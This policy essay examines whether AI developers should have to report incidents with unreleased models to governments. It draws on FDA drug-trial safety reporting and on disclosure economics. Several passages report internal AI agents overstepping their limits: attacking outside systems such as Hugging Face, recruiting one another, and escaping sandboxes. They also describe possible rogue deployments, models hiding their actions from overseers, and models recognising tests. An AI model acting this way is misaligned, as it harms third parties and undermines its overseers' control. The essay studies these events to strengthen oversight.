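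OpenAI had published eight reports on malicious use of its products since February 2024. They covered what outsiders did with released models and included nothing about how OpenAI's own agents behaved in testing.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rated nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Seven outside experts graded the companies without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute also sent the companies 35 questions, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

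One question asked whether a company has a written policy requiring it to notify authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if it won't release the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its policy required it to tell a regulator. Google cited its promise to "aim to share" information. The index shows no answer from Anthropic or Meta.

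The survey answers are hard to interpret because nobody checks them. Z.ai claimed to have all five emergency response elements on the institute's list, including a live drill and a 24-hour line to government agencies, but it has no published safety framework, and the experts gave it a D- overall. OpenAI described thresholds for escalating an incident and staff on call to respond. A few weeks later, its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a run, and the run's agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer may still have been accurate, since a company with a good procedure can make a bad decision.

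Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. These grades measure openness more than safety, so a high one may mean only that a company is more candid. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Documents can still reveal problems. The index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins, "rather than after".

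### When outsiders can look inside

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had better evidence than any of these studies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

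The companies didn't have the right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication. If a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn, readers might never know. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The report is therefore good evidence about the industry in early 2026, but not about which company had the weakest controls.

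Outside access can also uncover problems a company doesn't know it has. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic couldn't have disclosed these in a system card before he found them.

California officials may know more than the public does, because Cal OES has been entitled to summaries of internal-use risk assessments since January 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether these summaries resemble the filled-in template or are only a page long. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while empowering officials to verify it. Kwon and Casper are less optimistic and think officials can't check the summaries. Both views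 could be partly right, depending on how much expertise Cal OES acquires and how far companies cooperate when it asks questions.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The report won't have to cover the internal-use summaries. Since Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, the first report may describe very few incidents.

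## How drug trials report harm before approval

Drug companies must report harm from products they can't yet sell, so drug trials are the closest working precedent for a reporting duty on AI developers. In the United States, a company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). During the trial, regulations that date from 1987 require the company to send the agency an IND safety report when it learns of certain harms. Researchers and companies have sometimes reported far too little or far too much under rules of this kind.

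### Serious, unexpected and suspected

The text of the rule, known as 21 CFR 312.32, appears in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It calls the company or institution responsible for a trial the sponsor, and the doctors who give people the drug investigators. An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in someone taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The sponsor must send an individual report only if the event is all of the following:

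- **Serious.** The event results in death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Another important medical event can count if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.
- **Unexpected.** The investigator brochure, which tells doctors what is known about the drug, doesn't list the event, or lists it only in a milder or less specific form.
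- **Suspected.** There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused the event. This is a lower bar than proof, but a mere possibility isn't enough.

An event counts as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks it is, so the sponsor can't overrule an investigator who considers an event life-threatening. But the sponsor decides whether there is enough evidence to suspect that the drug caused the event.

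The rule also requires reports of some findings that aren't individual events:

| What the sponsor learns | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious, unexpected and suspected reaction has occurred | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |
| An unexpected and suspected reaction was fatal or life-threatening | 7 days after first receiving the information |
| Other human studies, or pooled results from several, suggest a significant risk to people | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |
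| Animal or laboratory tests suggest a significant risk to people | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |
| A known serious reaction is happening more often than the brochure or trial plan indicates, by a clinically important margin | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |

The longer deadline has the same weakness as California's, since the company's own decision starts the clock. The 7-day deadline avoids this weakness for the worst cases. A sponsor must also promptly investigate all the safety information it receives, from any source.

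Near misses aren't reportable as individual events. The definition of "life-threatening" expressly excludes a reaction that might have killed the patient had it been more severe. But a worrying result in rats can be reportable before the drug has harmed any person.

### One event through the three tests

Suppose a 58-year-old woman joins a trial of a new arthritis pill. Three weeks later her skin turns yellow, and her doctor sends her to hospital, where tests show that part of her liver tissue has died.

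The event is serious because she is in hospital. The brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, a mild sign of strain on the liver, so her much worse injury is unexpected. The rule gives almost the same example. One case is enough to suspect the drug because the rule lists liver injury among the uncommon events that doctors strongly associate with drugs. The sponsor must report the injury to the FDA and to every investigator giving people the drug within 15 days of deciding that it qualifies. If her doctor thinks she is at immediate risk of death, the limit is seven days from when the sponsor first heard about the injury.

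Now suppose she has a heart attack instead. It is serious, and it is unexpected because the brochure doesn't mention heart attacks. But people in their fifties have heart attacks without taking any new drug, so one case is poor evidence that the pill caused it. The sponsor shouldn't report this case by itself.

The sponsor should, however, compare heart attacks among people taking the pill with those in a control group. Suppose 12 of 1,000 patients on the pill have heart attacks, compared with 4 of 1,000 on a placebo. If the pill had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8 percent of the time. The rule requires a report when pooled data indicate that an event is more frequent in the treated group, but it sets no statistical threshold, so one sponsor might report these figures while another waits for more patients.

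Pooled analysis is also difficult in practice. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the real drug, because that knowledge could bias the results, but someone has to know in order to compare the groups. A 2015 FDA draft guidance recommended a safety assessment committee, planned unblinding and thresholds for reporting.

### What the FDA can do with a report

When a safety report arrives, the FDA already knows a good deal about the drug from the sponsor's application, which describes the planned studies and the results of earlier animal tests. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a sponsor may not start a trial until this application is in effect. It takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency allows an earlier start or imposes a clinical hold.

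A clinical hold can also stop a trial that is under way. No new patients may join, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA may impose a hold when patients face an unreasonable and significant risk, or when the brochure is misleading or materially incomplete. It can give the order by telephone and explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The trial can't resume until the FDA agrees.

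The FDA can propose to terminate a sponsor's application if the sponsor doesn't promptly investigate and report serious, unexpected events. The sponsor normally has 30 days to respond, but the agency can end the trials at once if it sees an immediate and substantial danger to health. A company that conceals a reaction therefore risks losing the chance to develop the drug, which could cost it far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's AI law.

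### When researchers reported too little

Investigators can miss a drug's effects when patients are already ill. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were testing fialuridine on 15 people with hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Seven developed severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants. Some patients in earlier, shorter trials had also died, but researchers had attributed those deaths to the patients' existing illnesses. This explanation was plausible because hepatitis B can destroy the liver, and the drug's damage could appear weeks after a patient stopped taking it.

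If a sponsor has to report only the deaths it suspects the drug caused, it doesn't have to report a death it sincerely attributes to something else. Comparing the deaths from all the trials would have given researchers a better chance of seeing the pattern. The current rule requires this kind of comparison, and allows a historical control group where a trial has no placebo group.

The other well-known failure came to light after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The NIH then asked researchers running similar trials about past harm. By the figures usually given, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 (about 6 percent) promptly.

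These figures cover only the reports that researchers had to send to the NIH under its gene therapy guidelines, not reports to the FDA, and some researchers may have told one agency and not the other. Many of the patients were seriously ill, so the figures also don't show that gene therapy caused 691 injuries. But they are good evidence that a reporting requirement can go largely unmet for years if nobody checks. The missing reports emerged only because a death led officials to ask for them.

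### When companies reported too much

By the 2010s, the FDA had the opposite problem of too many uninformative reports. Its cancer and blood-disease office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014, according to *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), a paper by FDA staff Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues. In a random sample of 160 reports from 2015, they judged only 22 (14 percent) to be informative.

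Most of the others shouldn't have been sent under the rule. Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, gives more of the paper's figures. More than half of the reports described events already listed in the drug's brochure or label. Only 38 of the 160 described events that were serious, unexpected and suspected of being caused by the drug. Sixteen of those 38 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, which leaves the 22.

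A sample of 160 is small, so the true share of informative reports could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 20 percent. The sample also covers only one office, which deals with very sick patients, in whom serious events are common, so the share could be higher for drugs tested on healthier people. If 14 percent was typical, the office was receiving roughly 2,400 informative reports a year among about 15,000 others. Jarow and colleagues warned that the volume could compromise the detection of real safety problems.

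Reports also take up the time of doctors running trials, because the sponsor must send each one to all of them. In a small survey of trial sites before 2010, staff spent a median of 15 minutes on each report and said that few reports had changed how they ran a study. At that rate, a report sent to 100 sites takes up 25 hours of staff time. This estimate is rough because few sites responded.

#### Attempts to cut the noise

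The FDA had tried to solve this problem before its staff drew the sample. Under the older rule, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reports*, a sponsor had to consider whether there was a reasonable possibility that the drug "may have" caused the event. That is hard to rule out for almost anything that happens to a patient. In 2010, the agency kept the phrase "reasonable possibility" but defined it to mean that there was evidence suggesting the drug caused the event. The new rule took effect in March 2011. One of its stated goals was to "eliminate uninformative individual case reports", according to slides from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, or CTTI (2021), which works to improve how trials are run.

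Companies were slow to change their reporting. In a survey about eight months after the rule took effect, most sponsors said they hadn't altered their approach to expedited reports. CTTI issued recommendations in 2013, but Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Sponsors' and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety* that anecdotal accounts and an FDA audit indicated most reports were still uninformative. Jarow and colleagues found that the number of reports per application rose slightly after the rule changed.

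They blamed differences between countries' reporting rules, companies' fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for pooled data. Fear of liability probably explains a lot. A sponsor that files an unnecessary report loses little, while one that wrongly leaves out a report may face lawsuits and lose its trial, so over-reporting is rational from a sponsor's point of view. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

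The FDA published general guidance in 2012 and drafts that dealt with pooled analysis in 2015 and 2021. It issued the final version in December 2025, more than 14 years after the rule took effect. According to the FDA (2025), the final version changes the recommended methods of pooled analysis so that sponsors need to unblind data less often, and adds advice for small drug programmes and rare diseases. The guidance isn't binding, and it is too recent to have much of a track record.

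Some AI researchers draw on experience like this when they recommend narrow reporting duties. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous requirements could swamp a system with poor reports. They would start with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events after an AI system's release, and leave less severe harms to voluntary channels. The FDA's experience supports their warning more than their remedy, because the agency narrowed its definition in 2010 and the number of reports didn't fall. A narrow definition may not reduce reports much if companies are more afraid of missing a report than of sending a useless one.

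### How far the comparison with AI holds

#### Permission

A drug sponsor needs the FDA's permission to start a trial, but a US AI developer doesn't need permission to test a model. This affects how much an official can learn from a report. FDA staff can compare a liver injury with the file they already hold on the drug, while a California official could receive a report about a model previously unknown to the state.

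Drug sponsors over-report partly because the FDA controls whether their trial continues. AI developers don't depend on Cal OES in this way, and its reading of the law has given them little reason to report anything. At least under the present state laws, they therefore seem less likely to send large numbers of useless reports than the drug figures suggest. They may be more likely to under-report, as happened in the gene-therapy episode.

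Requiring prior permission slows development. First trials in people can take up to two years in the US, largely because of bottlenecks in early development and applications, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*. The FDA is running a pilot to speed up the process, partly because China and Australia are faster. A 30-day wait would have taken up most of the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement of the model.

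Companies don't need to apply for permission for drugs meant only for laboratory or animal tests, as long as they ship them properly. Testing an AI model in a sealed environment is arguably closer to a laboratory experiment than to a trial on people. The comparison with a trial becomes stronger once the model has internet access or does real work for staff.

#### Consent

People in a drug trial have normally agreed to take part after hearing about the risks, and an ethics board has reviewed the study. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not consented when OpenAI's agents got into their systems. The case for notifying those affected is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs.

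The drug rule offers no model for notifying strangers, because it sends reports to the FDA and to investigators. It can rely on doctors who are watching a known group of patients and will usually notice if one becomes ill. But an organisation may not notice an attack by an AI agent, or may mistake it for spam, as the moderator of the German wiki did.

#### A written list of expected effects

The test of whether an event is unexpected works only because the investigator's brochure exists before anyone takes the drug. AI developers have no exact equivalent. A system card describes some known misbehaviour, but it normally comes out too late to be used this way for incidents before release.

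A developer could write such a list before staff begin using a model, but it would have an incentive to make the list as long as possible. If the list included "may evade controls", the developer could call almost any escape expected. The drug rule limits this by requiring specificity. A side effect common to a whole class of drugs still counts as unexpected until the brochure mentions it for the drug being tested. The FDA can also halt a trial over a misleading brochure, but no US official has that power over a developer's list.

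The drug rule's distinction between expected and unexpected reactions also fits AI poorly. Doctors and patients can accept a known side effect because the treatment may be worth it, but outsiders haven't accepted a model's known tendency to break into computers. That a developer predicted an attack would therefore be a poor reason not to report it. The drug rule also requires a report when known reactions become more frequent, but this helps only a little, because the usual number still wouldn't trigger a report.

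#### Counting doses and patients

The FDA can judge whether three liver injuries is a high number because it knows how many people took the drug and at what dose. An early trial usually has 20 to 80 participants, and the largest trials have several thousand. Each year, the sponsor reports how many people joined, how many dropped out, and who died and why.

The closest equivalent to a patient in AI testing is a run, but runs vary widely in length, tools and safeguards. Anthropic's rate of break-ins differed greatly depending on whether it counted cybersecurity tests or all its transcripts. Runs may also affect one another, as when OpenAI's agents recruited each other, whereas one trial patient's liver injury doesn't cause another's.

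AI developers have one advantage over drug companies, because they can run many more tests. If a reaction doesn't occur in any of 3,000 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. A developer can run a model hundreds of thousands of times and detect much rarer behaviour, if the runs resemble real use and someone examines the logs.

#### Replaying what happened

A doctor can take a patient off a drug and see whether she recovers, but can't repeat the same period without it. Engineers can restart a model from a saved point, change one instruction and run it many times. When Anthropic replayed one attack, it found that the original run had been misleadingly reassuring.

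Replay makes causes easier to investigate than in medicine. However, it works only if the developer has kept the model, the logs and a copy of the test environment, and no one can recreate a live website exactly as it was. A model may also detect that a replay is a test.

When a patient in a drug trial is harmed, the competing explanation is usually the patient's illness. Once investigators have traced an AI attack to a particular model, nobody doubts that the model did it, and the dispute is over whether the fault lies in the model or in the way staff set up the test. Requiring a suspected causal link before an event is reported would therefore exclude fewer AI events than medical ones.

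### What could work without a licence

A legislature could copy much of the reporting duty for drug trials without requiring developers to get permission to train or test a model. The most useful part may be the requirement to review safety information from any source and investigate it promptly, which would make it harder for a developer to justify leaving months of logs unread.

In each IND safety report, the sponsor must also identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new reaction in light of them. OpenAI saw several related signs between May and July 2026 and treated each as a separate fault. If it had been filing reports like these, somebody at the company would have had to connect the signs.

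The AI equivalent of the duty to tell every investigator would be a duty to warn everyone testing the same model. But the drug deadlines would be too slow for AI, since even a seven-day limit would have expired only after the UK AI Security Institute's troubled tests of Mythos 5.

The FDA can request further data on any safety report, and the sponsor must supply it within 15 days. Cal OES has no such power under SB 53, but it could be given one without a licensing system for AI. A state could also require yearly counts of runs and incidents and, as the FDA does for animal studies, reports of alarming test results. Under the FDA's safety reporting rule, a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm. A state could easily adopt a similar clause for AI, and the EU already has a similar principle.

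Clinical holds would be harder to copy. A state could let officials pause internal use of a model after an incident, even if the developer hadn't needed permission to start. But an FDA reviewer who halts a trial has usually had the sponsor's plans and earlier results for months. An official with only an incident report would have to decide within days whether to stop work on a system that only its developer understood.

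*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including pharmaceuticals, and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because companies that expect punishment are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. IND safety reporting comes close to doing both, since the FDA learns from the reports and can also end a trial. That may work because a sponsor can't go on testing its drug without the FDA's permission. An AI regulator that couldn't withdraw a licence would have to rely more on fines, or offer some protection to companies that report promptly.

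## Whether a reporting duty discourages testing

A company that fears punishment can keep quiet about the incidents it knows of or avoid looking for them. The state deadlines start only once a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that never searches its logs may never owe a report. Critics of a broad reporting duty can therefore argue that it would be self-defeating, because companies may choose not to look for incidents they would have to report.

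The objection that a reporting duty discourages testing also applies to reviews of old records. Anthropic, for example, found its break-ins by searching stored transcripts. The objection holds only if the duty covers just what the company knows, the company can decide how hard to look, and reporting hurts the company. Most proposed remedies are meant to change one of these conditions.

### Why a right to stay silent can encourage testing

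Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with models of a seller who can test a product before selling it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a result they called paradoxical: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that testing costs nothing in this model, so buyers know that a silent seller could easily have tested. If sellers may hide bad results, buyers are suspicious of silence, so a seller with a decent product tests it and publishes the result. If sellers must disclose any results, silence shows only that the seller hasn't tested. Buyers then treat the product as average, so the seller can choose not to test.

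In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a firm that doesn't know how much harm its product will cause but can pay for testing to find out. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news. One of their examples of a disclosure duty is the FDA's rule on safety reports from drug trials.

In a simplified example with invented figures, six firms each have a product that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A firm earns 100 if buyers know the product is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous, and 60 if they think the chances are even. A test costs 10 for four of the firms and 50 for the other two.

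If disclosure is voluntary, the four firms with cheap tests run them. On average, two find their products safe and publish the results, and two find their products dangerous and say nothing. Buyers then see four silent firms, two with dangerous products and two that haven't tested. They put the chance that a silent firm's product is dangerous at 75 percent, and each silent firm earns 40.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
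|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a firm that doesn't test | 40 | 60 |
| Average earnings of a firm that tests, before paying for the test | 70 | 60 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 30 | 0 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests has an equal chance of earning 100 or 20. That averages 60, the same as without testing, so no firm pays for a test. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, mandatory disclosure reduces testing but doesn't end it, because a firm that knows its risk can also set a better price.

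Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure could be better for society, and they couldn't find simple conditions that determine which. In the example, buyers learn under voluntary disclosure that two products are safe, but two firms knowingly sell dangerous ones without telling them. Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it clearly should require disclosure too, since firms could no longer avoid bad news by not testing.

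Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier been more favourable to a duty, concluding that mandatory disclosure by sellers is socially desirable. He reasoned that sellers who can hide bad results have too much reason to test, because they profit from searching for good news even when the search is worth less to society than it costs.

Bar-Gill and Porat argue that whether a disclosure duty discourages testing depends on whether buyers and sellers start with the same information. They imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. If she must disclose a surveyor's findings, she may not hire one, because without a survey buyers will assume her house is like any other. Meanwhile, owners of sound houses pay for surveys they don't need, to distinguish themselves from her. So when a bad finding would lead to repairs, the duty discourages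 the owners who most need to investigate. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it has a better idea than any official of whether its logs contain evidence of problems.

Even so, mandatory disclosure is the better rule in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, because a buyer won't make repairs based on a survey the owner hides. Voluntary disclosure can be better once they add other features, such as an owner who can make repairs before the sale. This matters for AI because a developer can retrain a model or fix a sandbox before release without telling anyone.

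#### What changes when the seller is an AI developer

The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model can't use test results to make their products safer. AI developers test largely to improve safety, so they would have some motive to test under any disclosure rule. An incident report may go only to officials, and then it needn't affect sales in the way the model assumes.

Reporting can also tell third parties whose system harmed them, a large benefit that the model leaves out. In the model, disclosures help buyers decide what to buy. When a prototype broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company needed to know whose agent had its credentials. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than in the model when third parties are harmed, even if disclosure has the same effect on testing.

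Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information it should have disclosed. If it can't, a firm can test and illegally hide the result without being caught, so the duty won't discourage testing much or produce many reports.

Liability could also change whether a reporting duty discourages testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the disclosure rule has no effect on testing if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, because buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. But this works only if victims can identify who harmed them, and RubyGems couldn't determine from its own records whether AI agents had attacked it.

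### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to search its logs for signs that a model has escaped its test environment. The search costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a danger. If it does, the company saves $50 million by fixing the problem early. A company interested only in money will search if the chance of finding a danger times the gain from finding it exceeds the cost of the search.

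| Rule | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected gain | Does the company search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.1 × 50 − 2 | 3 | Yes |
| A report costs the company 40 | 0.1 × (50 − 40) − 2 | −1 | No |
| Confidential filing cuts the cost to 10 | 0.1 × (50 − 10) − 2 | 2 | Yes |

With no duty, the company fixes the danger but officials never hear of it. With the costly duty, nobody finds the danger, which is the worst result and the one critics of a broad duty have in mind. With confidential filing, the company finds the danger and officials learn about it.

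The duty stops the search if a report would cost more than $30 million. That limit falls when the danger is rarer. With a 5 percent chance of finding something, it is $10 million. The worst behaviour of AI models tends to be rare, so a duty could most discourage the long searches that would uncover it. Cheap searches are harder to discourage. Anthropic's staff found the company's first three break-ins in about a day. If a search cost only $100,000, a report would have to cost more than $49 million to stop it at the original odds. But if a report cost more than the $50 million the company would save, even a free search would not be worth running.

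#### If the law requires the search

A rule that requires the search can lead a company to search even if reports cost just as much as before. Suppose a company that skips the search faces a $15 million fine and a one in five chance of getting caught, for an expected cost of $3 million. Searching loses the company only $1 million on average, so it searches. But it would still rather not, which gives it a reason to search badly.

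#### If outsiders might discover the event

The calculation above assumes that a company can avoid the costs of reporting by not looking, which is often wrong. If a victim or researcher traces an attack to the company, it will face the publicity and investigations anyway. Suppose outsiders would discover half the events that the search would have found, and each discovery would cost the company the same $40 million as a report. A company that never looked would then pay an average of $20 million per event. The expected gain from searching rises from −$1 million to $1 million, so the company searches. The break-even chance of discovery is one in four. If discovery by outsiders cost $60 million, because the company would also look negligent or secretive, the break-even chance would be one in six.

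Of the 2026 cases, outsiders traced the German wiki posts and the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, but they might never have noticed the Medicare breach. A model that deceives only its own developer leaves nothing for outsiders to find. The objection that a reporting duty discourages testing is therefore strongest for failures that stay inside the company, and fairly weak for attacks on public websites.

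### Evidence that companies avoid looking

No study seems to have directly examined whether a reporting duty discourages AI developers from testing. A good study would compare how much developers tested before and after a duty took effect, but outsiders rarely know how much testing goes on.

The closest evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which studied what developers report about matters such as privacy and the environment, and included interviews with some of them. Developers' own reporting was weak where bad findings could hurt their reputation or attract regulators, and it scored near zero on privacy, labour and environmental effects. This fits the objection that a reporting duty discourages testing. But one interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help the product or the business, or "if regulation forces us", which suggests that rules can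 also lead to testing. Other interviewees blamed a shortage of staff and a lack of meaningful tests. A low score also doesn't show whether a company never tested or tested and withheld the results.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage testing more than any reporting duty would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that they hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and expects the same in AI. The evidence shows that companies hide what they find, but not that they avoid looking for problems. The legal risk exists whether or not a government requires reports.

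Publicity could have a similar effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that media backlash after public incident reports could lead developers to obscure safety information, or outside assessors to soften their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues, however, think developers have only weak incentives to mislead officials in reports on internal use. That seems plausible for facts like how much computing power goes to internal models, but less so for incidents, where developers would be more tempted to mislead.

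Other industries offer only indirect evidence. Drug companies have mostly over-reported, but they can't sell a drug without running trials. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to US aviation authorities. A collision with a bird is rarely anybody's fault, so whoever reports it has little to lose, which fits the worked example. But pilots don't have to search for bird strikes, so the figure doesn't show how a reporting duty affects searching.

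CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic carried out their large log reviews in 2026 while California's SB 53 was in force, but the law gave them little reason not to look, because hardly anything they found was likely to meet its reporting threshold. They were also under heavy public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. Their reviews therefore don't show whether a broad reporting duty would discourage them from looking when scrutiny is lower.

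### Remedies

#### Minimum testing and aggregated reports

Arnold and Llerena at the Institute for Law and AI warn that if a report is due only after a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. The states' internal-use summaries have this flaw. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum.

It is hard to decide what the minimum should be. Suppose a superficial search costs $500,000 and has a 2 percent chance of finding the danger. If a report costs $40 million, the company loses $300,000 on average from this search and $1 million from the proper one. If either search satisfies the law, the company will choose the superficial one. Regulators often don't know enough to prevent this. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests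 with a heavier rider or of how long the brake cables last. AI tests would be harder to specify because models change within months, and a rule written for chatbots in 2024 would probably have missed agents that recruit one another.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that no company suffers for uncovering a problem. Officials could still learn how often models escape and which controls fail. But there are so few frontier developers that an official might easily guess which one had submitted a distinctive case. Aggregated reports also don't help a victim that needs to change its passwords, so companies would still have to notify victims separately.

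#### Confidentiality and safe harbors

Confidential filing works in the example because it cuts the cost of a report by three quarters. The real saving would depend on how much of that cost came from publicity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about placing outside reviewers inside AI companies, describes a similar trade-off. Developers may be more willing to accept reviewers if the findings stay private, but then outsiders can't judge the quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems reviewers found. One compromise in the paper is for reviewers to publish their own report after giving the company a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions.

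Another possible compromise is to delay disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat propose a rule under which a seller must disclose bad news only after the contract is concluded. This encourages more investigation than immediate disclosure would, though less than a right to permanent silence. An AI company could report confidentially at once and publicly after fixing the flaw. Other developers with the same flaw would have to wait for the warning, unless officials passed it on privately.

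A safe harbor reduces the legal risk of reporting. GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reporting. An earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could make an upfront payment, refunded in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

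Safe harbors can't do much about bad publicity, and they can be too generous. Suppose a company that reported promptly after a break-in had to pay little compensation for the harm. Finding the danger early might then save it only $20 million instead of $50 million. Even if a report cost just $10 million, the search would lose the company $1 million on average, as it did under the costly duty. A safe harbor should therefore protect a company from penalties for what its report reveals, but leave it responsible for damage to others. As publicly described, the November 2026 federal proposal to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents didn't draw this line clearly.

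Wei and Heim suggest avoiding the conflict with separate systems. Companies and their staff could send voluntary reports to a body that only studies failures, while a regulator could conduct audits in response to public complaints. But developers would have to trust the two bodies to stay separate, and the Federal Trade Commission chairman's seat on the Super Intelligence Force gives them some reason to doubt that.

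#### Periodic reports

Arnold and Llerena credit METR with arguing that periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush assessments before a release. METR has also called for regular, industry-wide outside assessments of the risks from internal use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time.

Requiring reports on a schedule reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because a report is due whether or not the company finds anything. If the report must also list the searches the company ran, a company that ran none has to say so. The duty also covers cancelled releases and prototypes the company never meant to sell.

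But a company must still report any bad findings, so it still has a reason to avoid finding them. The schedule also doesn't determine how hard a company looks for problems, and a quarterly report is too slow for a victim whose systems an agent is still using. Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid notice for a small number of severe incidents, and would let companies send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem.

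#### Exempting tests designed to elicit bad behaviour

The state laws' exemption for tests meant to elicit deception protects useful research. Researchers may provoke a model into lying hundreds of times in a week to learn when it lies and whether a monitor catches it. If each lie could lead to a report, the most useful tests would create the most reporting work, and a company could reduce that work by choosing tests that its models always passed.

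The exemption can also let real incidents go unreported, because it depends on the setting of the deception, not its consequences. If researchers ask a model to mislead a simulated supervisor and it also alters the developer's real logs to hide what it did, the developer could argue that this happened in the context of a deception test. The developer also describes the purpose of its own tests, so it has a reason to label a broad audit as a search for every kind of deception.

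A wider exemption, for all evaluations, would exclude even the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four break-ins.

A better exemption might cover only what the testers asked for. Under that rule, Anthropic would not have had to report the escape its researchers requested in the sandbox test of Mythos Preview, but it would have had to report the model's unrequested posts on public websites.

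## Arguments for and against government visibility before release

Even if a reporting duty didn't discourage testing, people would still disagree about how much a government should know about unreleased models. They are often arguing about different kinds of visibility, which can mean hearing about incidents, receiving regular risk reports, or having access to the model itself. An argument about one of these may have little bearing on the others.

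| Degree of visibility | What officials get | Example | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A notice after something has gone wrong | Critical safety incident reports in California | A dangerous model that hasn't failed yet |
| Regular risk reports | The company's own assessment, on a schedule | California's internal-use summaries | Anything the company overlooked or left out |
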